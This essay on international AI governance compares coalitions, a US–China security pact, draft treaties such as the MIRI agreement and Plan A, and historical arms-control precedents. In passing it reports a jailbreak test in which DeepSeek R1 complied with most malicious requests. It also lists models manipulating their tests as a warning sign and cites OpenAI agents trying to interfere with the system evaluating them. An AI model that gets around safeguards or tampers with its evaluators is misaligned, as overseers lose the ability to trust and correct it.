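Amodei would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies", but there is no agreed list of democracies. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden has classed India as an "electoral autocracy" since 2021, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a "flawed democracy". President Biden invited Pakistan and Iraq to his 2021 Summit for Democracy, but not Hungary, an EU member, or Turkey, a NATO ally. Commercial interests also affect the choice of partners. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies.

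The coalition could instead judge countries by what they do with AI. Amodei suggests this when he says members must reject AI-powered repression and have legal safeguards against it. But the United States might fail that test. Amodei notes that American agencies can buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close that loophole.

For chips, a few members may be enough. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain, and people rarely dispute that these five are democracies. Taiwan's membership would cause a different problem, because China claims the island as its territory. The other members would also have to trust the United States, which could be difficult after its export order of June 2026 cut off users worldwide, including allies (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing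 and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

### Chinese models inside the coalition

Export controls do not affect Chinese models already in use in member countries. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese open-weight models, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs warn that removing the models later could take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

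Such a ban could make important systems less dependent on China, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model. Anyone who has a model's files can also remove its safeguards, and Chinese models often have weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

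Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If that continues, a dangerous capability that the coalition's companies keep behind safeguards would be freely available about four months after their models first had it. That would give software defenders little time, because many flaws are patched slowly.

The coalition could widen the gap by stopping distillation and smuggling. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now tend to keep their best models to themselves, as American ones do. That would help more than any ban on using the models, although the companies are doing it for their own reasons and could stop.

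### Would a rival attack first?

The larger the coalition's lead, the more its rivals may fear it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in 2025. China might fear American AI in the same way. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the American advantage became permanent. Taiwan also makes most of the chips, so a war there could destroy the coalition's main source of power.

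The proposals give China reasons to worry. Amodei wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, and has written that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate about a slowdown want to contain China.

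In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals. They focus on the rivals' worst fear, that AI might give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way in everything and keep that power indefinitely. They are not sure this is possible, since the United States would have to make itself almost immune to nuclear retaliation. But a rival that believed it was possible might attack to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Experts disagree widely on how likely such an attack is.

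A state can easily promise not to abuse this power, but the promise is hard to enforce once the state has it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to trade or cooperate, but a dominant state might no longer need them. The state could also get new leaders, or its current leaders could change once they held this power.

Spending money to show good intentions does not solve this either. Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and leaving them alone 40. If the government pays 20 in advance to prove its goodwill, domination is worth 80 and restraint 20, so it still prefers domination. If it would instead lose 70 only by attacking, domination is worth 30 and restraint 40, so it prefers restraint. The penalty therefore has to depend on what the government does later, and it has to exceed the extra value of domination. If AI made domination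 worth 1,000, a penalty of 70 would not deter the government.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips as a penalty. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest also revive Drexler's idea of defensive weapons that cannot fire first. They admit that both ideas are speculative and far from anything the US government would accept today.

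Other measures could start sooner. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and fuller reports on covert operations. These requirements would need careful wording, because one earlier war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict partly by whether it lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over in hours.

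No single measure would reassure a rival that was certain of American domination, but rivals are unlikely to be certain. They may doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. If Chinese leaders gave each of these three things a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it, they would put their chance of being destroyed at 12.5%. Measures that halved only the last of the three probabilities would lower that to about 6%, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse option.

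These measures to reassure China would be hard to reconcile with the coalition's other policies, such as tightening export controls, which China regards as hostile. A smaller lead would frighten China less, but it would also give the coalition less time to work on safety.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

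Without the United States, the six governments cannot decide where Nvidia's chips go, and they have no lead over China that would give them room to slow down. They could bar untested models from their own markets, but the Call does not commit them to do so. Its promises cover some of the leading American developers, even though the US government did not join. But if OpenAI or Anthropic held back a model for outside testing, Google could release a similar one in the meantime. The shared alerts may be more useful, because a government that cannot stop a dangerous model can still warn its hospitals and power companies about it.

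## How would a security pact between rival powers work?

The Paris Call did not include the two countries that build the most powerful AI models. A world security pact would start with them. Countries join such a pact because they fear what the other members might build, whereas members of an alliance such as NATO promise to defend one another against outsiders. Unlike a federation, a pact leaves its members with their own armies and courts, and they have to enforce the rules themselves.

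The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was a security pact between rivals that lasted three decades. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors, while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and no higher authority could make either country comply.

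### Gubrud's fifteen-minute doubling

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made an early case for such a system in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on molecular manufacturing. He expected several countries to acquire self-copying machines at about the same time and use them to make weapons. If the machines copied themselves every 15 minutes, a country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, with a sixteenth as many machines. No government could safely wait to see what its rival did. The race would slow only when materials or energy ran short, perhaps within hours.

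Gubrud doubted that nuclear weapons would keep the peace in such a world, because swarms of tiny devices might find hidden submarines or disable missiles in their silos. He also thought AI that could run factories and armies without people would cause similar instability, even without molecular machines.

Gubrud thought states could verify a promise not to mass-produce such weapons or prepare factories for them if they let their treaty partners monitor their territory. In the long run he wanted "an integrated international security system" with common rules on weapons. States would keep their own local laws, and there would be no world government that could turn into a tyranny. But he also called this system "in effect a single global regime", and he did not explain who would act if a great power broke the rules. He expected weak controls to collapse in the first serious crisis. He argued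 that the best time to agree on strong ones is in peacetime, when the public is least worried about war and puts the least pressure on governments.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed current text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its 15 draft articles and commentary cover much of what Gubrud left out. The institute is a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods.

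The members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce such a system, the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one.

The United States and China would lead the pact because neither can pause AI development for long alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, a third would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers expect most other governments to join because both superpowers would press them to and because only members could buy AI chips.

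An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. They could admit other countries later. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, propose changes to the rules and coordinate inspections. Its Director-General could change the training limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either superpower could veto the Technical Body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for every other member.

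The agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not accept Taiwan joining as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

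### Training, chips and research

The draft measures training by the number of calculations it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports it first, uses only approved techniques and needs permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a finished model | Banned |

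Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses, and they keep the 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds in the 2026 conference version of their paper. The upper threshold is low enough to prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025, but the separate limit on further training would stop developers from improving them very much.

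Members would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored buildings. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An enthusiast with a few chips could therefore do small, permitted training runs, but banned runs would be very slow.

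Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from both the United States and China, because a country could use the machines to build up its own supply of chips and then leave the pact.

The draft also bans work on faster AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal. The Director-General could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, from the training cap unless the United States or China objected.

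This is the kind of relinquishment Bill Joy wanted, with an attempt to draw the boundary he never drew. The boundary would still cause problems, because a better way to train a medical model may work equally well for a chatbot. Restricting ideas is also legally difficult in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in a private office. The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in 1979 but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

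Leaving the chips in place also means a country could break the agreement quickly. By the draft's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ cap in under three hours and 100 times the cap in 12 days. The 2015 nuclear agreement, by comparison, aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI. If governments destroyed the chips and chip factories instead, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

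### How a fixed cap wears away

A cap on calculations loosens as methods improve, and Scher and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, training at the cap would then achieve what today takes

10²⁴ × 3^*t* calculations.

After three years, that is 2.7 × 10²⁵, slightly more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues took their assumed rate from a study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated a halving time of about eight months, so the match between the two is not independent confirmation. That study's data end in 2023, before AI did much AI research, so the current rate could be higher.

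| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the 10²⁴ cap allows after three years, in today's terms |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 times (a halving every four months) | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |

Governments could lower the cap to compensate, but they would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips too. If efficiency tripled each year, that limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, inspectors would have to monitor anybody who owned a single H100. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments should not do even if they could.

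That is their main reason for banning the research itself. If the ban cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the cap would weaken about as much in eight years as it otherwise would in three. Developers would also be limited to techniques on an approved list for any training above 10²² calculations. The Technical Body could test the resulting models to see whether methods were improving anyway, and tighten the limits if they were. The cap also starts below the level that Scher and colleagues think is dangerous, which leaves some room for error.

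A single discovery could suddenly use up that room. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. A secret breakthrough of that size might leave no trace until someone used it.

The draft also restricts the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones, a weakness that has grown since 2025. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate AI research, an agreement would also have to control their use, and that monitoring use is harder and might become impossible. AI has since begun to speed up its own development, so anyone negotiating from this draft now would need to add rules on what companies may do with their existing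 models.

### Who acts when somebody cheats?

If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would first deny it chips. Then they would impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. If all that failed, or there was no time for it, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing the data centre. The attacker would have to explain the target and purpose in public, keep the attack proportionate and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

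Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But the article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject the view that it permits attacks on a threat that has yet to appear. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it. A non-member could reasonably regard the bombing of its data centre as an act of war.

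The same rules apply to members, including the two on the Council. Because the Council acts only by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding that it had cheated. Each could also refuse a surprise inspection of its own sites. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish the great powers' veto over punishment, but the Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, which makes the agreement easier to sign but means that the only remedy against one superpower is for the other to act alone. A promise not to retaliate might hold after a small attack by a hacker, but it is hard to believe it would hold if Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas.

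The threat would work better on smaller countries, which could not easily buy chips and would have both superpowers against them. Between the two superpowers, the agreement relies mainly on each being able to see that the other is keeping its word.

### Plan A: publish the research

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, wants the two powers to share their research instead of banning it. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes how countries would publicly declare their computing power and stop all new training, probably under a system that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones. After long negotiations, training would resume under "Total Research Transparency", which would require every leading company to publish its algorithms and give others access to its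 models.

Publication would show each government how far the other had got, and would let outside scientists look for dangers that a company had missed. A company would also gain less from rushing, since competitors could soon copy its discovery. But so could anyone else, including countries outside the agreement. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter objects that the plan does nothing to slow the search for a fundamentally more efficient way of learning. If someone found one, Plan A's controls on computing power would weaken, as a fixed cap would, and the method would already be public.

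The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks researchers can probably make superintelligence safe if they have enough time. He does not expect a slowdown to leave the world poor, and suggests in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy might still double every year. He also does not think superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Semafor reports that some people who want faster AI development dismiss the plan because they reject that idea, which misses his point.

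According to the plan, the first treaty could fall through and research on verification could take longer than hoped. *Executive summary*, a Substack digest of the plan, says a secret Chinese project would almost certainly fail if the checks worked as planned. Whether they would is very uncertain, because the checks do not exist yet.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes how the American government might come to want such a deal. In the scenario, after several shocks like the release of Mythos, the government realises that it cannot control events while the race continues. The plan is meant for a government already frightened. Lifland would accept either Plan A or the draft by Scher and colleagues, which his group calls "Plan S". He wants a pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

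### Wagman's warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the U.S. and China agree in advance on when to brake AI development, rather than accept a fixed cap that applies from the first day whether or not danger is close. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries can reach such an agreement without shared values or trust, as long as they agree that neither wants AI that escapes human control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

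The pact would list early warning signs, such as:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
- models becoming better at manipulating the tests that people give them
- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or hacking skills
- an unusual jump in the computing power a developer uses
- changes that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before anyone built the dangerous system.

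Wagman accepts that no inspection system can catch every breach. She wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that a government prefers to comply. How detectable depends on the stakes. Suppose that undetected cheating gains a country *G* and that getting caught costs it *C*, compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating is then a bad bet if the chance of getting caught is greater than

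*G* / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* is 100 and *C* is 300, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the country expects AI to give it lasting dominance and values that at 1,000, the chance has to exceed 77%. Detection also has to come early, while other countries can still punish the cheat.

Wagman's former field, the fight against money laundering, offers a partial precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, where she chaired a group on risk, sets international rules for it. The task force has no police, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. This puts strong pressure on small economies, but great powers are harder to punish. In 2023 the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it.

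The warning signs are harder to measure than chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. American and Chinese officials could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to slow down. Unless they had agreed on numerical thresholds in advance, the side that was ahead would have a strong incentive to call the evidence unclear.

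Some of the signs may already have appeared. Wagman cites the attack in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. AI is also doing more of AI research. If the two governments set the triggers low, developers might have to slow down on the day the pact began. If they set the triggers higher to make signing easier, the pact might do nothing until very late.

### Sabotage without a treaty

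Rivals might also restrain one another by threat alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would sabotage its project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the AI's training, and bomb the data centres if that failed. Knowing this, no country would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already more or less in this position, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to defend.

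This system needs no signed treaty or Council, and it could work even while the two governments refused to talk. But they would still have to agree, at least informally, on what would provoke an attack. A nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run for a chatbot may look much like one for a system that could win a war. A cyberattack that ruins a training run may also look like an ordinary technical fault, so the victim might not realise it was a warning.

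Iran's experience suggests that sabotage mostly gains time. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran still had an enrichment programme in 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed it. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Rendall and colleagues worry that uncertainty about AI could make such crises worse, because each side might overestimate its strength and think it could win a war. Some analysts fear that AI could find a rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear deterrent and has less reason to attack. But a government that feared losing its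 deterrent might still strike first.

The threat of sabotage also does not ensure safety. A country could avoid an attack by advancing slowly or secretly, and the threat would not require it to test its models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could still use sabotage, but only under written conditions and after following a procedure for settling disputes. The two approaches therefore overlap, and the threat of sabotage could continue if a pact collapsed.

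| Design | What it limits | What starts the restriction | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, chips and research | The treaty takes effect | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Plan A | Training, then secrecy about research | Both powers agree to pause | Other parties detect the project and try to stop it |
| Wagman | Specified steps in development | Agreed warning signs appear | Penalties large enough to make cheating a bad bet |
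| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Attempts to dominate through AI | A rival feels threatened | Sabotage, from hacking to bombing |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical means for a coordinated slowdown.

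The letter calls for the ability to slow down, which is much less than a slowdown, and this helps explain why people from competing companies could all sign it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Xi Jinping came to Washington on a state visit two months later. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements on AI, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence"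 and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term.

A hotline places no limits on either country, but it could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, officials in Washington could explain before Beijing treated it as an attack. Scher and colleagues put secure channels in the second of six stages on the way to their full agreement. Earlier steps include a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. Later in the second stage, the two governments would tell each other about large training runs before starting them.

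The Cold War is a mixed guide to how soon further agreements might follow a first one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. AI might take much less than nine years to reach the capabilities that a pact is meant to prevent.

Commentators expected little from the summit, though the headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds "Don't count them out either." In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi replying that if the Americans thought their AI was spinning out of control, they should do something about it. That reply would have some justification while American companies are ahead and their own employees are asking for a slowdown.

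Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the visit as "short on breakthroughs". It also reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that people must keep control of the technology. Afterwards, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, asked whether the two powers could compete without permanent confrontation. Such statements are easy to make, but Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would make a deal easier than many in Washington assume.

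Both countries would still have to make painful concessions to protect themselves from a danger that their leaders may not believe in. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft gives up the American lead in AI. It would also let members buy chips from one another with few obstacles, so the United States would have to drop most of the chip controls it has placed on China since 2022. China would have to allow American inspectors into its data centres and let the United States veto its larger training projects.

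The two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen in the week of 16 November, and Liu and Widder expected them to continue the talks on AI (*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026).

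## How should one choose between a federation, a coalition and a pact?

A government can back more than one of these arrangements. The United States could lead a coalition now while negotiating a pact with China. But steps towards one arrangement can make another harder to reach, so it helps to compare them.

| | World federation | Leading-state coalition | World security pact |
|---|---|---|---|
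| Speed of founding | Slow, probably decades | Fast, a year or two | Depends on the rivals |
| Coverage | Everyone | Members and their customers | Rivals, then smaller states |
| Power to enforce | Strongest | Strong against customers only | Strong against small states only |
| Danger of abuse | Highest | Moderate, mostly for outsiders | Lowest, at least for great powers |
| Ease of undoing | Very hard | Easy | Easy |

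A federation is slow to set up because every state would have to give up some sovereignty, and even the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which asks for much less, took decades to build, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A coalition can start quickly because its members mostly trust one another and need nobody else's consent. A pact can proceed only as fast as its most reluctant great power will agree to.

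The three arrangements differ in which countries they reach. A federation's laws would apply in every country. A coalition reaches outsiders only through goods they have to buy from it. A pact starts with the rivals that matter most, which can then press smaller states to join.

**Enforcement.** A federation could prosecute individuals and send its own forces against a member state, though perhaps not a nuclear-armed one. A coalition can cut off supplies but cannot inspect a rival's laboratories. The great powers in a pact can together punish a small state but can restrain each other only by threats.

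A federation carries the greatest risk of tyranny because nobody outside it could resist. A coalition may use its lead to dominate outsiders, but they can still arm themselves. The members of a pact remain rivals and watch one another, although they might jointly oppress everyone else.

The choice depends partly on how each arrangement can be undone. Leaving a federation could lead to civil war. A coalition can fade when its members lose interest, as happened to CoCom, the strict Western system of export controls against the Soviet bloc. A weaker arrangement replaced it after the Cold War (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). A member can leave a pact by giving notice, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six months.

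### An invented example over 30 years

How much is speed worth compared with strength? In this example, every figure is invented. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% until an arrangement starts. It then falls to 0.8% under a coalition or 0.2% under a federation. If the arrangement takes *F* years to found and leaves a yearly risk of *q*, then

total risk over 30 years = 1 − 0.98^*F* × (1 − *q*)^(30 − *F*)

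| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Coalition after 2 years | 23% |
| Federation after 15 years | 28% |
| Federation after 5 years | 14% |
| Coalition after 2 years, replaced by a federation after 15 | 16% |

The slow federation does worse than the coalition because it leaves the world unprotected for half of the 30 years. A federation would have to start within about 11 years to match the coalition.

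The five-year federation looks much safer, but it might become a tyranny. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, an added tyranny risk of about 0.46% a year would cancel the federation's whole advantage over the coalition. Nobody can estimate the risk of tyranny that precisely, so the federation's lower estimated risk of catastrophe is a weak reason to prefer it, even if it could exist in five years.

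The choice also depends on how long the interim period lasts. If a mature defence arrives after ten years, the total risk is 9.9% under the coalition and 10.5% under the five-year federation. But if the coalition collapsed after ten years in operation and the yearly risk returned to 2%, the total risk over 30 years would be 38%. This possibility matters for AI, because the coalition's control of chips may last only a few years.

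A pact that took five years to found would be better than the coalition if it cut the yearly risk to 0.65% or less. So the pact would need to be only a little more effective than the coalition, which seems plausible if it restrained a rival that the coalition could not.

The example leaves out the risk of war. A one-off 11% chance of a catastrophic war while the federation was being founded would also cancel the five-year federation's advantage. Founding a coalition could be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on shifts in power between states. They add that a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its missiles. A coalition that became much more powerful than its rivals could make both dangers worse.

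The example also ignores lost benefits, delays to defences and changes in the yearly risk over time.

### When do powerful states accept limits?

The option in the last row of the table is almost as good as the five-year federation and much less demanding. However, it depends on a general regime replacing the small group, and powerful states would have to accept that regime.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states are most willing to accept limits when they do not know who will win a race. They compare this with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People who do not know their future place in society have a reason to choose rules that protect whoever ends up worst off.

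Another invented example shows how this works. Suppose winning a race is worth 100 to a country, losing costs it 150, and an agreement not to race is worth 0. A country with a chance *p* of winning expects

100*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

from racing, so it prefers the agreement if *p* is below 60%. If two rivals each think they have a 50% chance, both will sign. If one is clearly ahead with an 80% chance, it will refuse, however eager the other is. If both are overconfident and each puts its own chance at 70%, both will refuse.

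This is awkward for a coalition that wants to get ahead first and negotiate later. Anthropic may be right that China would cooperate more readily if it were far behind, but the United States would then have less reason to accept limits itself. The main exception is a danger that threatens the winner too. If American leaders believed they might lose control of their own AI, even a large lead would not make racing attractive.

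Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Britain could give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and its analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to nuclear deterrence. Similarly, both superpowers could accept the 1987 missile treaty because they kept other missiles that could hit the same targets. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to an exception. It capped battleships, then the main measure of naval power, but it had no inspectors, and Japan left in 1936.

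A pact on superintelligent AI would therefore be new, which is a reason to doubt that it will happen soon. But few technologies have been powerful enough to test whether such a pact is possible.

*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) suggests working with the interests of powerful states. A few states would keep the technology, stop it from spreading, and promise to protect countries that went without it. The nuclear powers behaved roughly this way. American officials in the 1960s feared a world with dozens of nuclear-armed states, and today there are nine. This arrangement is easier to maintain than a limit on all states because cheating matters less. A tenth country to get the bomb would change the balance of power far less than the first did.

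The club does little about dangers its own members create. If each new generation of AI is riskier than the last, three developers racing one another may be only slightly safer than ten. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests a compromise in which most countries join, but the leading AI powers get permanent seats or extra votes.

### How far supplier groups have grown

The exporters' club that met in London after India's 1974 test became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It began with seven countries and now has 48, including China. The members published their first rules in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991, when revelations about Iraq's secret weapons programme helped to revive the group. The next year they extended their controls to industrial equipment that is also useful for making bombs.

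The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. It has grown from 15 countries to 42, plus the European Union, but Russia and China do not belong. Its biological lists cover more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, according to Harris in *Concluding Observations*.

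Both groups grew mainly by admitting countries that had something to sell. Their rules are voluntary, and neither group can punish a member that ignores them. Commercial and strategic interests also weaken the rules. Harris notes that countries selling reactors have resisted tighter conditions. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to conduct nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. China has since blocked India from becoming a member.

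The nuclear group has the easier job because, by Harris's count, fewer than ten countries supply reactors and the technology for enriching uranium. The supply of advanced AI chips is similarly concentrated, but the supply of pathogens and downloadable models is not.

Neither group has become a general regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and about 190 states eventually joined, but it began as a bargain between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. They could agree because the treaty mainly restricted other countries.

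### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better example of a small group that grew. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed it to limit CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

A country that stays out of a treaty banning a product can benefit from other countries' restraint while still making the product itself. The Montreal Protocol made this less profitable by restricting trade. Members could not import the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined from 1990, or export the chemicals to them from 1993. Members later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals from these countries. A country that obeyed the rules without joining could ask for an exemption, so the restrictions depended on its behaviour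 and not only on whether it had signed.

The pressure grew with each new member. Suppose that staying outside saves a country *G*, and that losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it *L*. If the members make up a share *m* of the world market, the country does better to join once

*m* > *G* / *L*.

With invented values of 10 for *G* and 40 for *L*, the country joins when members account for more than a quarter of the market. The negotiators made sure the treaty started above any threshold this modest by requiring countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption to ratify it before it took effect.

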